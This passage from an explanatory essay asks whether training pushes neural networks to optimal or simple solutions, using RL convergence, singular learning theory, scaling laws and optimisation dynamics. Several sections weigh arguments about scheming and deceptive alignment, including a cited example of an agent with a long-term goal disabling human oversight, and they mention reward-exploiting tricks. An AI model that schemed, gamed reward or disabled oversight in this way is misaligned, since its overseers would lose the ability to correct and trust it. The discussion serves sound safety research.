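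Plain policy gradient is slower but safer in this respect. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) cites a proof that, with sampled rewards and any constant learning rate, the plain method converges to the best option if training continues forever. The paper extends the result, under some conditions, to policies that compute each score as a weighted sum of an option's features. But a guarantee for unlimited training may be of little practical use. Chi, Chen and Wei describe problems with many situations and long horizons where the plain method needs an exponential number of steps, or more, to get within 0.15 of the optimal value. As in the example, it is slow because the best action's probability gets too close to zero.

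Language models may run into the same difficulty. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without using some tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them in training. If graders catch a crude trick several times early in training, the agent may also stop trying anything like it and never discover a subtler version that works.

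Regularisation, which Byrnes raises, can block A even when exploration is not a problem. The standard method for training language models on human feedback subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model departs from its starting version. The best possible policy under this combined score, given by Chi, Chen and Wei, multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A's reward advantage of 0.02 therefore raises its log-odds by 0.02/β in total, however long training lasts. With β = 0.1, the log-odds rise by 0.2, which takes A from 0.1% to about 0.12%. For A to reach even odds, β would have to be below 0.003.

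In this case, training reaches the optimum of the reward minus the penalty. An analyst who looked only at the reward would wrongly expect A. The penalty therefore doesn't refute the claim that training drives systems towards the optimum, but it makes the objective more complicated to predict from.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, a system's objective should become a better guide to its behaviour as training continues and as the system becomes more capable. An agent that can't predict its raters gains nothing by aiming at their ratings, so A has no advantage over B. If a more capable agent could exploit enough of the raters' mistakes to widen the gap from 0.02 to 0.2, A would reach even odds ten times sooner. The objective here is the score used in training, including the raters' mistakes, so behaviour can become easier to predict without improving.

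Independently trained systems should also grow more alike, and in one simple setting this follows from a theorem. Developers sometimes add a bonus for randomness in an agent's choices to keep it exploring. Chi, Chen and Wei explain that the best policy is then unique, with each action's probability proportional to e^(value/τ), where τ sets the size of the bonus. With τ = 0.01, policy A would end up at 88% whether it started at 0.1% or 99.9%. Without the bonus, differences between runs would persist if A and B both earned exactly 1.00, because expected updates would leave their probabilities unchanged.

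The theorem covers policies that store separate scores for every situation, and nobody has proved the same for large networks. The guarantees also depend on which situations training visits. As Mei and colleagues note, the earlier proof that plain policy gradient converges to the optimum assumes that episodes can start in any situation. If training never visits a situation, its scores keep their initial values. Two training runs could therefore produce policies that behave the same in every situation visited in training but differently under distribution shift.

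Agents that earn the same reward could also have different aims. *The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds that could all earn the maximum. One aims at reward itself, or at something closely tied to it. Another pursues a long-term goal of its own and earns reward to gain influence later. The third has several narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, which together lead to the same actions. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up, stresses that these agents may behave identically in training but very differently in use. For instance, an agent with a long-term goal might disable human oversight once it had the chance. Christiano's argument applies when one way of thinking earns more reward than another, so it doesn't determine which of these agents training produces if they all earn the same amount.

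More varied training might break some of these ties. A patchwork agent may have no motive that fits a new kind of task, while an agent that aims at reward can already work out what to do. The original essay predicts that each such task will shift training towards the more general aim. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, and a patchwork with one suitable motive for each could then get just as much reward.

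## The case that simplicity decides which solution is reached

If several solutions score equally well in training, the score can't explain why a run ends at one of them rather than another. Some researchers think simplicity explains it. They argue that simple rules fill most of the set of near-optimal solutions, even if that set is enormous, so training nearly always ends at a simple one. If they are right, an analyst could predict what a network does on new inputs by finding the simplest rule that fits its training data, without knowing what happened during the run.

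### Why simple rules take up more room

A network's weights determine its function, meaning which output it gives for each input. Many weight settings can produce the same function. The physicist Ard Louis and his collaborators Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Chris Mingard call the correspondence between weights and functions the parameter-function map, and they argue that it is heavily biased towards simple functions.

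Even a single neuron with two inputs, x and y, shows such a bias. Let each input be 0 or 1, and let the neuron output 1 if ax + by + c is positive and 0 otherwise. There are sixteen possible functions of these inputs. If we pick a, b and c at random between −1 and 1, 27% of the choices give a neuron that always outputs 0, and another 27% give one that always outputs 1, so the two simplest functions fill more than half of weight space. "Output 1 only if both inputs are 1" fills about 2%. A single neuron can't compute "output 1 if exactly one input is 1", so that function fills none of the space.

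Suppose the training data contain two examples, (x, y) = (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the right output for both is 0. Four of the sixteen functions fit. A weight setting picked at random from those that fit the data has a 72% chance of computing "always output 0". If the four functions were equally likely, the chance would be 25%.

In larger networks, a simple function leaves more of the weights free than a complex one does. Suppose a network's weights take up 100 bits of memory. If a function needs 20 particular bits to have the right values, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ settings compute it. A function that needs 30 particular bits has only 2⁷⁰ settings, about a thousand times fewer.

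The volume hypothesis applies this to generalisation. It holds that training finds solutions that generalise well because they fill more of weight space than solutions that generalise badly. Bad solutions do exist. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training got 98.5% of new examples right, although many of the bad solutions lay close to the good ones in weight space. This result is compatible with the volume hypothesis, but the experiment didn't measure how much space each kind of solution fills.

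### Measuring volume with the learning coefficient

When weights can take any value in a range, the settings that fit perfectly often have no volume at all, just as a point has no area. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead measures how quickly the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks as the margin ε tightens. Levine gives the law for small ε as

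v(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here v(ε) is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A solution with a small λ is simple in the sense that this volume shrinks slowly as ε approaches zero. The multiplicity m, a whole number, adds a milder correction.

For a single weight with loss w², the near-optimal settings run from −√ε to √ε, a length of 2√ε, so λ is ½. With two weights and loss a² + b², they form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. The loss a²b² also depends on two weights, but its near-optimal settings form a cross-shaped region of area 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ is only ½, with a multiplicity of 2. The table gives the share of settings that are near-optimal when each weight ranges from −1 to 1.

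| Loss | λ | m | Share at ε = 0.01 | Share at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ½ | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% |
| a²b² | ½ | 2 | 33% | 5.6% |

Tightening the margin a hundredfold shrinks the disc a hundredfold, but it shrinks the cross only about sixfold.

The mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that in simple cases where the loss is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. If a network has ten weights and its loss is the sum of the squares of eight of them, λ is 4, because the other two can change without affecting the loss. In a regular model, where every change to the weights changes the function, λ is half the number of weights.

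Neural networks are singular, which means that some changes to the weights don't change the function. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it has no effect. Murfet considers this kind of freedom fairly uninteresting because it exists throughout weight space. The theory becomes informative when some solutions have more freedom than others. If all the weights out of a neuron are zero, the weights into it can take any value, so a solution that doesn't need that neuron can have a smaller λ.

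Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only for small models. For larger ones, they estimate it by sampling weights around a solution. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) checked this method on a linear network with 100 inputs, r hidden neurons and 100 outputs. In theory, its λ is r(200 − r)/2. When r is 100, the network has 20,000 weights and a λ of 5,000, while a regular model with as many weights would have a λ of 10,000. The estimates followed a curve of the predicted shape, but its coefficients were about 13% too small.

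### How Bayesian learning trades fit against simplicity

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of adjusting a single setting, as gradient descent does. The learner starts with a prior probability for each setting and multiplies it by the probability of the data under that setting. Rescaling these products gives the posterior, the learner's updated probability for each setting.

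The free energy of a region of weight space measures how much of the posterior the region receives. It is

F = −log ∫ p(data | w) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior and the integral runs over the region. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy gets the most.

A rough argument shows why λ appears in F. After n examples, a setting whose average loss is ε worse than the region's best has lost ground to it by a factor of e^(nε). Settings within about 1/n of the best have therefore lost little, and settings much worse than that hardly count. The region's total is about e^(−nL) times the volume v(1/n), where L is the average loss of its best setting. Since v(1/n) shrinks roughly like n^(−λ), taking the negative logarithm gives

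F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Watanabe's theorem makes this precise for large n. It adds a term, −(m − 1) log log n, and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model with d weights, the second term becomes (d/2) log n, a standard statistical penalty on the number of weights.

If two regions fit equally well, the odds favour the one with the smaller learning coefficient, λ, and those odds grow with the amount of data. If the coefficients are 10 and 12, the odds in favour of the simpler region after 1,000 examples are about 1,000², or a million to one. Levine gives the expected extra loss on new data after n examples as roughly λ/n when the model can represent the true source exactly, so in that case a smaller λ also means better predictions from the same number of examples.

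### When the worse solution wins

A learner can also end up in a simpler region that fits the data less well. Lakkapragada writes the total free energy as approximately the minimum of nL + λ log n over all regions, so the learner effectively settles in whichever region has the lowest value.

Suppose region A contains a simple solution with a λ of 10, and region B contains a more complicated one with a λ of 50. The best setting in A has an average loss 0.01 higher than the best in B. A's penalty for misfit is therefore 0.01n larger than B's, while its penalty for complexity is 40 log n smaller.

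| Examples (n) | A's extra misfit, 0.01n | B's extra complexity, 40 log n | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | A |
| 42,600 | 426 | 426 | Roughly equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | B |

The learner prefers A until about 42,600 examples and B after that. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. A has about 99% of the two regions' combined probability at 42,100 examples, and B has about 99% at 43,200. An analyst who had watched the learner use rule A from 1,000 examples to 42,000 would have had little warning that 3% more data would switch it to rule B.

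Until the switch, the learner may not be making the best predictions it could. If the formula λ/n applied to each region separately, A's extra loss on new data would be 0.01 + 10/n and B's would be 50/n. B would then predict better beyond 4,000 examples, but the learner would stay with A until 42,600. The preference for simplicity can therefore keep a learner at an adequate solution long after another would predict better.

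The same competition arises when a Bayesian learner has to infer a computer program from examples of its inputs and outputs, a problem Murfet and Troiani (2026) study in *Programs as Singularities*. Programs are discrete, so they have no volume of their own. To give them one, the paper imagines that the machine running a program sometimes misreads the code, and lets the probability of each misreading vary continuously. A program has a small λ if many such errors leave its output unchanged. Murfet and Troiani show, for instance, that error correction within a program can put an upper limit on its λ.

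A program that gives some wrong answers can then receive most of the posterior for small to moderate n, provided it fits well on average and its λ is small. With enough data, the posterior shifts to a correct program. Two programs that give the same answers can have different learning coefficients, so one may receive much more of the posterior than the other. The parameter-function map does not capture this distinction because it groups together all settings that compute the same function. Which program is favoured affects behaviour if the two agree on every training input but differ on others.

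Murfet and Troiani warn that the smaller terms in the free energy may matter a great deal for programs. In the example with regions A and B, if the bounded remainder favoured B by 50, the switch would also come earlier, at about 37,100 examples instead of 42,600. The formula is therefore better evidence that such switches can happen than of the exact number of examples at which they happen.

### Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner

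The most obvious objection is that nobody trains large networks this way. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to all weight settings at once, so it can shift from A to B however far apart they are, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights step by step. If every route from A to B passes through a region of high loss, a run that has settled in A may stay there even with 100,000 examples. Gradient descent can also miss a large region if it starts far away and the slope leads elsewhere.

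Defenders reply that the two processes are more alike than they look. Levine cites a derivation by Khan and Rue in which stochastic gradient descent, the usual small-batch version, approximates a Bayesian update rule. If the right amount of random noise is added to each small step downhill, and the process runs for long enough, it visits weight settings exactly in proportion to their posterior probability. Researchers use a version of this process to estimate λ.

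But ordinary training doesn't add that noise, and it may end long before the frequencies settle. In his AXRP interview, Murfet says that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent isn't rigorously justified, and he treats it as a source of predictions that experiments can test. The number n also means different things in the two cases. For a Bayesian learner it counts the examples in the data, while a training run often goes through the same examples many times.

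### Simple for one network, complicated for another

Predicting that a network will learn the simplest rule also requires knowing what counts as simple for that network, which can depend on details that seem trivial. In the single-neuron example, writing "off" as −1 instead of 0 doesn't change the information in the data or the functions the neuron can compute. But with the same random weights, the two constant functions now fill 17% of weight space instead of 54%. Given the same two training examples, the chance of "always output 0" drops from 72% to 29%.

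Lakkapragada reports a more worrying case in a footnote. A wide, flexible network memorised the points of a wave-shaped curve, while another network represented the curve directly as a sum of waves and generalised. The memorising network had the lower estimated λ, because so many changes to its weights made no difference. This shows that a low λ alone doesn't identify a solution that generalises. It doesn't show that training a single network would lead to memorisation, because the two networks had different designs. The geometry in Murfet and Troiani's theory similarly depends on which machine runs the programs.

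Belrose and Pope raise the related objection that if "simple" means "has a short description", which outcomes are simple depends on the language used to describe them. If that language gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, then calling an outcome simple only repeats that it is likely. A defender can answer that a particular system's architecture is known, so which solutions it tends to reach is a matter of fact. That answer saves the theory, but it means we can't predict the solution by asking which rule seems simplest to a person. Measuring λ doesn't fully replace that method, because the estimate describes a solution that has already been found.

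### Simple does not mean intended

Even if training reliably finds the simplest solution, that solution may not be the one the designers intended. Levine stresses that the theory does not rule out training favouring a shortcut that matches the intended solution on the training data.

In the corridor, "go right" may well have a smaller λ than "go to the coin", because it doesn't require the agent to find the coin. Suppose λ is 10 for "go right" and 50 for "go to the coin", as for A and B, but the coin is misplaced so rarely that the losses differ by only 0.001. The Bayesian learner then needs about 527,000 examples before it switches to "go to the coin". If the coin is never misplaced, the two losses are equal, so the learner never switches, and more data of the same kind would make it more confident in "go right".

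*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk by Evan Hubinger, describes a similar case, in which a network learns to distinguish blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. When the colours are swapped, the network could classify the objects by colour or by shape, and it consistently uses colour. If the designers wanted it to recognise shapes, every training run would fail in the same way. Someone who knew about the preference for colour could predict this failure, although it would not show in the training score.

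### High and low path dependence

Hubinger's talk also covers how much a training run's history affects its result. Under high path dependence, similar runs can end at very different networks, depending on what each learned first. Predicting the outcome then requires comparing the paths to each possible network, including how many changes each path needs and how much each change improves the score. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. The data and the network's bias towards some functions are then enough to predict the result.

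The view that training settles on whatever solution it reaches first fits high path dependence, and the simplicity view fits low path dependence. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites copies of BERT, an early language model, that researchers trained further on the same data. Some pairs of copies generalised alike, and others very differently. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites small networks that learn arithmetic. They perform badly on new problems for a long time and then suddenly get them right, which suggests that the early period hardly affected the outcome. He also cites Mingard and colleagues' finding that training reached particular functions about as often as random sampling of weights that fit the data.

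This evidence doesn't settle the matter for large systems. BERT's copies differed in behaviour, which the simplest version of low path dependence doesn't allow. The arithmetic problems have an exact answer, which may leave less room for variety. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence when he gave the talk, but treated low and high path dependence as ends of a continuum. Mixed cases are also possible. For instance, similar runs might all end at the same network, and someone who watched the early part of one run might also be able to predict where it would end.

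### What there is more of

Hubinger used the distinction to argue that training will by default produce deceptive systems that behave well only to get through training. Joe Carlsmith, who calls such systems schemers, presented one of the main arguments in his report *Scheming AIs* as a matter of counting possible goals. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal, whereas other systems need fairly specific goals to earn high reward. Since there are more ways to be a schemer, training should tend to produce one unless something else favours the alternative.

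Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove neural networks can't generalise. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the examples can give any of those sums for each remaining problem, so almost none of the functions that fit get even half of the remaining problems right. If we counted functions, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, but it generalised.

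They object that the argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The rule gives contradictory answers when people divide the outcomes differently. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a well-known problem about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to sample the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we randomly pick the chord's two ends, 1/2 if we randomly pick its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we randomly pick its midpoint.

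For neural networks, one answer comes from the parameter-function map, which links each setting of the weights to the function it produces. In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others replied that the mistake was to count functions instead of weight settings. Simpler functions have more weight settings, so counting settings predicts that networks will generalise. The two counts can differ widely, as with the two-input neuron, where "always output 0" had a 25% chance by one count and 72% by the other. One commenter concluded that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument.

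This reply defeats the comparison with addition but doesn't restore the original conclusion about schemers. Suppose it takes g bits of weights to specify the intended goal exactly, while a schemer's goal can be anything, but scheming needs s bits of additional machinery, such as reasoning about when to behave well. Schemers then fill 2^(g−s) times as much of weight space as models with the intended goal. They are about a thousand times as common if g is 50 and s is 40, and about a thousandth as common if those values are swapped. The conclusion therefore depends on the sizes of g and s, which nobody has measured.

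Some participants think s is small for a highly capable system, because it must already plan and model other people. But g may be small too, because a network that already represents what its developers want might need only a few more bits to make that its goal. Scheming could also require extra computation each time the system acts, which a count of bits doesn't measure. In that case, a training process that favours fast computations over short descriptions would make schemers less likely.

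Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of the counting argument can't justify a number that low by itself, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. They also offer positive reasons, such as evidence that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. This bias would count against a schemer, which would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody was watching. But the bias can't be absolute, because a language model already has to change its answer when a single word such as "not" is added to a question.

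The 2026 forum post is more moderate. Its author agreed in the comments that counting gives some evidence, but said this evidence gets weaker the further the counting is from how training works. As an analogy, the author said that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could build an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. A commenter argued that almost any reasonable way of sampling minds would still make friendly ones rare unless someone deliberately built friendliness into the sampling. The author answered that this was another counting argument, this time about ways of sampling.

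### Whether "many shapes pass the test" explains why alignment is hard

A version of the dispute resumed after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to material accompanying the book, an AI might pursue something other than what it was trained for because there are many ways to perform well in training. A drawing in one article illustrates this with many different shapes that cover the same small patch. The patch represents the training data, and the shapes represent the AI systems that could result.

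In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, a critic who shared the authors' worries about superintelligence argued that this explanation was wrong because it would also rule out things that deep learning already does well. For example, AI assistants follow instructions in many languages even though most of their instruction training is in English. In the coin game, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make agents go to it. An enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but they were more complicated than "go to the coin".

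The main reply was that simplicity doesn't remove the problem. One participant expected unwanted results to vastly outnumber wanted ones for something like human values, even after weighting each outcome by how much training favours it. Others pointed out that the simplest rule behind a dataset may rely on regularities that people don't notice, so training could find exactly the pattern in the data and still produce a system that looks strange to its developers.

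The two sides are partly discussing different failures. The drawing of many shapes suggests underspecification, whereas the replies mostly argue that every run could end at the same wrong goal, much as every run would learn to rely on the surgical ink. Repeating a run with new seeds can expose underspecification but not a mistake that every run shares.

A shared mistake is easier to fix once someone has identified it, because developers can then add data on which the intended rule and the one that training tends to produce give different results. The designers of the coin game could do this because they knew that agents were going right instead of looking for the coin. Developers of a system with thousands of possible uses may not know which two rules to separate.

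## How close trained networks come to the optimum

The disagreement between Christiano and Turner depends partly on how far training reduces the loss. Researchers have estimated how far language models are from the best possible predictor. On some smaller tasks they can also work out the right answer and compare it with what a network does.

### Why large runs stop while the loss is still falling

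Developers of a large language model usually have a fixed computing budget. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Doubling the size of the network on the same budget therefore means halving the amount of text.

To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

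L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the minimum set by the unpredictability of human writing. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) finds that adding weights or text doesn't lower E. A/N^α is how far above E the loss of a perfectly trained network with only N weights would be. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The best attainable loss L* for a network of a given size is therefore about E + A/N^α, and only B/D^β measures how far above L* the trained network's loss is.

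Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, used the same amount of computing but was four times as large and was trained on about a quarter as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. So Gopher's developers could have trained a better model with the same amount of computing.

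Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per weight became a rule of thumb for "compute-optimal" training. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Some developers deliberately train small models far beyond this ratio because small models are cheaper to use. A compute-optimal training run also ends while its loss is still falling.

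### Estimating the loss that remains

Nobody can observe the floor E directly, so the estimated distance to it depends on the fitted curve. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. The new estimate of the floor was 1.82 per token instead of 1.69. The table applies both fits to Chinchilla.

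| Estimated loss per token | Hoffmann and colleagues' fit | Besiroglu and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Shortfall from limited size | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shortfall from limited training | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Total above the floor | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Chinchilla typically gave the correct next token a probability about 15% lower than an ideal predictor would have, based on the newer fit, or about 20% lower based on the original fit. The newer floor has a standard error of 0.03, so even the 15% figure is rough.

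The original fit was itself an optimisation that stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged its errors instead of summing them, so the remaining improvements looked too small for it to continue. Once Besiroglu and colleagues had also corrected for rounding, the old curve seemed to fit the data nearly as well as the new one. But the old curve puts the optimum for a model like Chinchilla at about 70 training tokens per weight, while the new one puts it at about 20.

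The formula also shows why developers don't train until the gap closes. With the newer exponents, halving both shortfalls takes about 7.3 times as many weights and 6.7 times as much text, or roughly 49 times as much computation, and halving them again multiplies the computation by another 49.

Later work gives reasons to be cautious about the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits are much worse when they leave out the floor, and that they badly underestimate how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to training runs that used little computing and tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much. The formula's predictions got worse as that difference grew. The floor is an extrapolation to infinite size and data, so it may be even less reliable.

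In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured models' losses on web text collected in August 2026, which most of the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Their best estimate of the floor is 0.317 nats per byte. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and a byte is roughly one English character.) The best model they measured, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334, about 5% above that floor.

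Even a difference of 0.016 per byte adds up over a text. For a passage of 100 bytes, an ideal predictor would typically assign about five times as much probability to what was actually written. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider floors from 0.260 to 0.334 plausible. With a floor of 0.260, the factor is about 1,600. With a floor of 0.334, DeepSeek's model is already perfect, but only because they capped the range at the lowest loss any model had achieved. Their curve alone would have allowed floors up to 0.352, which is impossible because a model has already done better. They describe the floor as the most important uncertainty in their results.

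Another of their measurements, which doesn't need a floor, combines the predictions of several networks that differ only in their random seed. The combined prediction has a lower loss than the networks have on average. By the law they fitted to one family of models, combining three networks of 9.7 billion weights lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats per byte. The networks' average loss must therefore be at least that far above the ideal predictor's. They could still be close to the best that a single network of their size can do, because such a network might not be able to produce the combined prediction.

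### What a fixed step size leaves behind

More computation doesn't help if the steps are too large for the weights to settle. Near a minimum, the loss along each direction is roughly ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and S is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the step size. If S is greater than 2/η, the weight overshoots the bottom by more every time. For example, with a step size of 1 the threshold is 2, which is exactly the curvature of the loss w², so the weight keeps jumping back and forth between the same two values.

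The largest curvature of the loss in any direction is called the sharpness. Standard theory suggests that training works only if the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the step size. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that training often crosses this threshold and continues to work. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier trained with a step size of 0.01, which reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. Its weights then oscillated more and more widely along the direction of largest curvature, and the loss rose. But the sharpness soon fell below 200 and the oscillations died down. This cycle repeated for the rest of training, while the loss fell over the long run.

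A simple network illustrates why the sharpness falls. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and is trained to return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is (1 − ab)², so every pair with ab = 1 gives zero loss. The sharpness at these points is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at a = b = 1 but about 32 at a = 4, b = 0.25.

Suppose training starts at a = 4, b = 0.26, where the loss is only 0.0016. With a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200, and the weights settle at the nearby minimum. With a step size of 0.1, the threshold is 20, and the weights start to swing. The loss reaches 33 after seven steps. The eighth step takes the weights to about a = 0.64, b = 1.33, and they then settle near a = 0.73, b = 1.38, where the sharpness is about 5. The swings moved the weights from a sharp minimum to a flatter one, although the network computes the same function at both.

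Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, propose that this movement also helps real networks generalise. They trained a network on images of clothing and found that the steepest directions gradually rotated during an instability. When they cut the step size to a fifth partway through, the directions rotated back. In their experiments, larger steps improved performance on new data only when they exceeded the stability threshold, and large steps early in training still helped if smaller ones followed. The University of Oxford announced the journal version of this work in 2026, in *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*.

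The explanation is incomplete. Wang and Roberts prove that instability rotates the steepest directions in simplified networks, but how training becomes stable again is a conjecture. They also found that the amount of rotation sometimes predicted generalisation better than sharpness did. This is less surprising given the example with a and b, where two minima with very different sharpness behave identically on every input.

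A large step size affects how close training comes to the optimum because it rules out some solutions. Cohen and colleagues describe training by a smooth average path, which they call the central flow. The loss along this path falls steadily, and the measured loss is higher by an amount caused by the swings around the path. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same path as a limit of gradient descent. The path lowers the loss while staying where the sharpness is at most 2/η, where η is the step size. In the example, the flattest perfect solution has a sharpness of 4, so training can't settle at any perfect solution if the step size is above 0.5.

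*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) tested several such smooth models of training on three kinds of network. With step sizes of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, the sharpness along the central flow stayed at the predicted values of 40, 40 and 20. These results concern gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step. Cohen and colleagues note that training with small batches has shown similar behaviour, but their theory doesn't yet cover it.

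### Noise from small batches

Small batches can also keep the loss above its minimum. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and two training examples, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The average loss is w² + 1, so the best weight is zero. But a step that uses only one example moves w towards 1 or −1, even when w is already zero. If each step picks an example at random, w never settles, and its average loss eventually exceeds the minimum by η/(1 − η), where η is the step size. The excess is about 0.11 for a step size of 0.1 and 0.01 for a step size of 0.01.

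In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a fixed step size minimises a quantity from physics, the free energy F = U − TS. Here U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the weights (a measure of how widely they wander), and T is a temperature that rises with the step size. This free energy is different from the Bayesian one. At zero temperature, minimising F means minimising the loss. At higher temperatures, the weights wander more and the loss is somewhat higher, as in simmering, but here the temperature comes from ordinary training.

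They tested the idea by training two sizes of image classifier for 1.6 million steps at many fixed step sizes. The smaller network couldn't fit all of its training examples. Its loss levelled off at a higher value when the steps were larger, though runs with the smallest steps hadn't levelled off by the end. The larger network behaved similarly at moderate step sizes, but at small ones its loss kept falling towards the minimum and the estimated temperature fell towards zero.

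The two networks differ because the noise disappears at the minimum only if the network can fit every example perfectly. Each example's gradient is then zero, as it would be in the one-weight case if two examples were both fitted best by w = 1. If the network can't fit every example, their gradients still push the weights in different directions at the minimum. Sadrtdinov and colleagues point out that many large language models are in this second situation, because their training sets are far too big to memorise. Developers can lower the remaining loss by reducing the step size towards the end of a run.

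The physics analogy is weaker evidence than the measured losses. Sadrtdinov and colleagues could only approximate the entropy, and they chose each temperature so that the observed result would minimise F. They could test only whether such a temperature existed and rose with the step size, which it did over most of the range. To hold the effective step size constant, they also kept the weights on a sphere, which developers don't normally do.

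### Getting lower with a different method

Another method may be able to remove any training loss that SGD leaves. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compared SGD with L-BFGS, which uses recent steps to estimate the curvature of the loss. This version of L-BFGS also searched for the best step length at each iteration and used the whole training set, so it was not limited by a fixed step size or small batches.

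In one experiment, researchers trained four small networks on images of handwritten digits, using methods including SGD and L-BFGS. Three networks classified the digits, and the fourth, an autoencoder, compressed and reconstructed them. For each network and method, the researchers started from 75 random settings and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. L-BFGS reached a considerably lower training loss than SGD on all four networks, so SGD had missed weights with a lower training loss.

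Those weights often did worse on new images. As L-BFGS continued, its test loss rose sharply for the three classifiers, though not for the autoencoder. But when Yu and Morozov stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two methods did about equally well, so L-BFGS did worse only when it ran long enough to overfit.

The comparison is good evidence that the training method affects how close a network gets to the lowest training loss. It doesn't show why, because L-BFGS and SGD differed in their use of curvature, step lengths and batches. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with tens of thousands of weights. A language model that sees most of its text only once has much less opportunity to overfit, so a lower training loss would more often mean better predictions.

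### Partial rules

A low average loss doesn't show whether a network has learned the rule behind a task. Arithmetic is a useful test because the rule is known. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues examined how four language models released between 2021 and 2024 answered short problems such as 226 − 68. They identified the parts of each network that affected the answer, then looked at individual neurons.

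Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic using many neurons that each recognise a simple pattern and raise the probability of the answers that match it, rather than a general procedure like the column method taught in schools. For example, one neuron might favour results between 150 and 180, another results ending in 8, and a third results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Many answers fit each pattern, but only 158 fits all three. The researchers found that combinations of such heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy, and that they were already its main source early in training.

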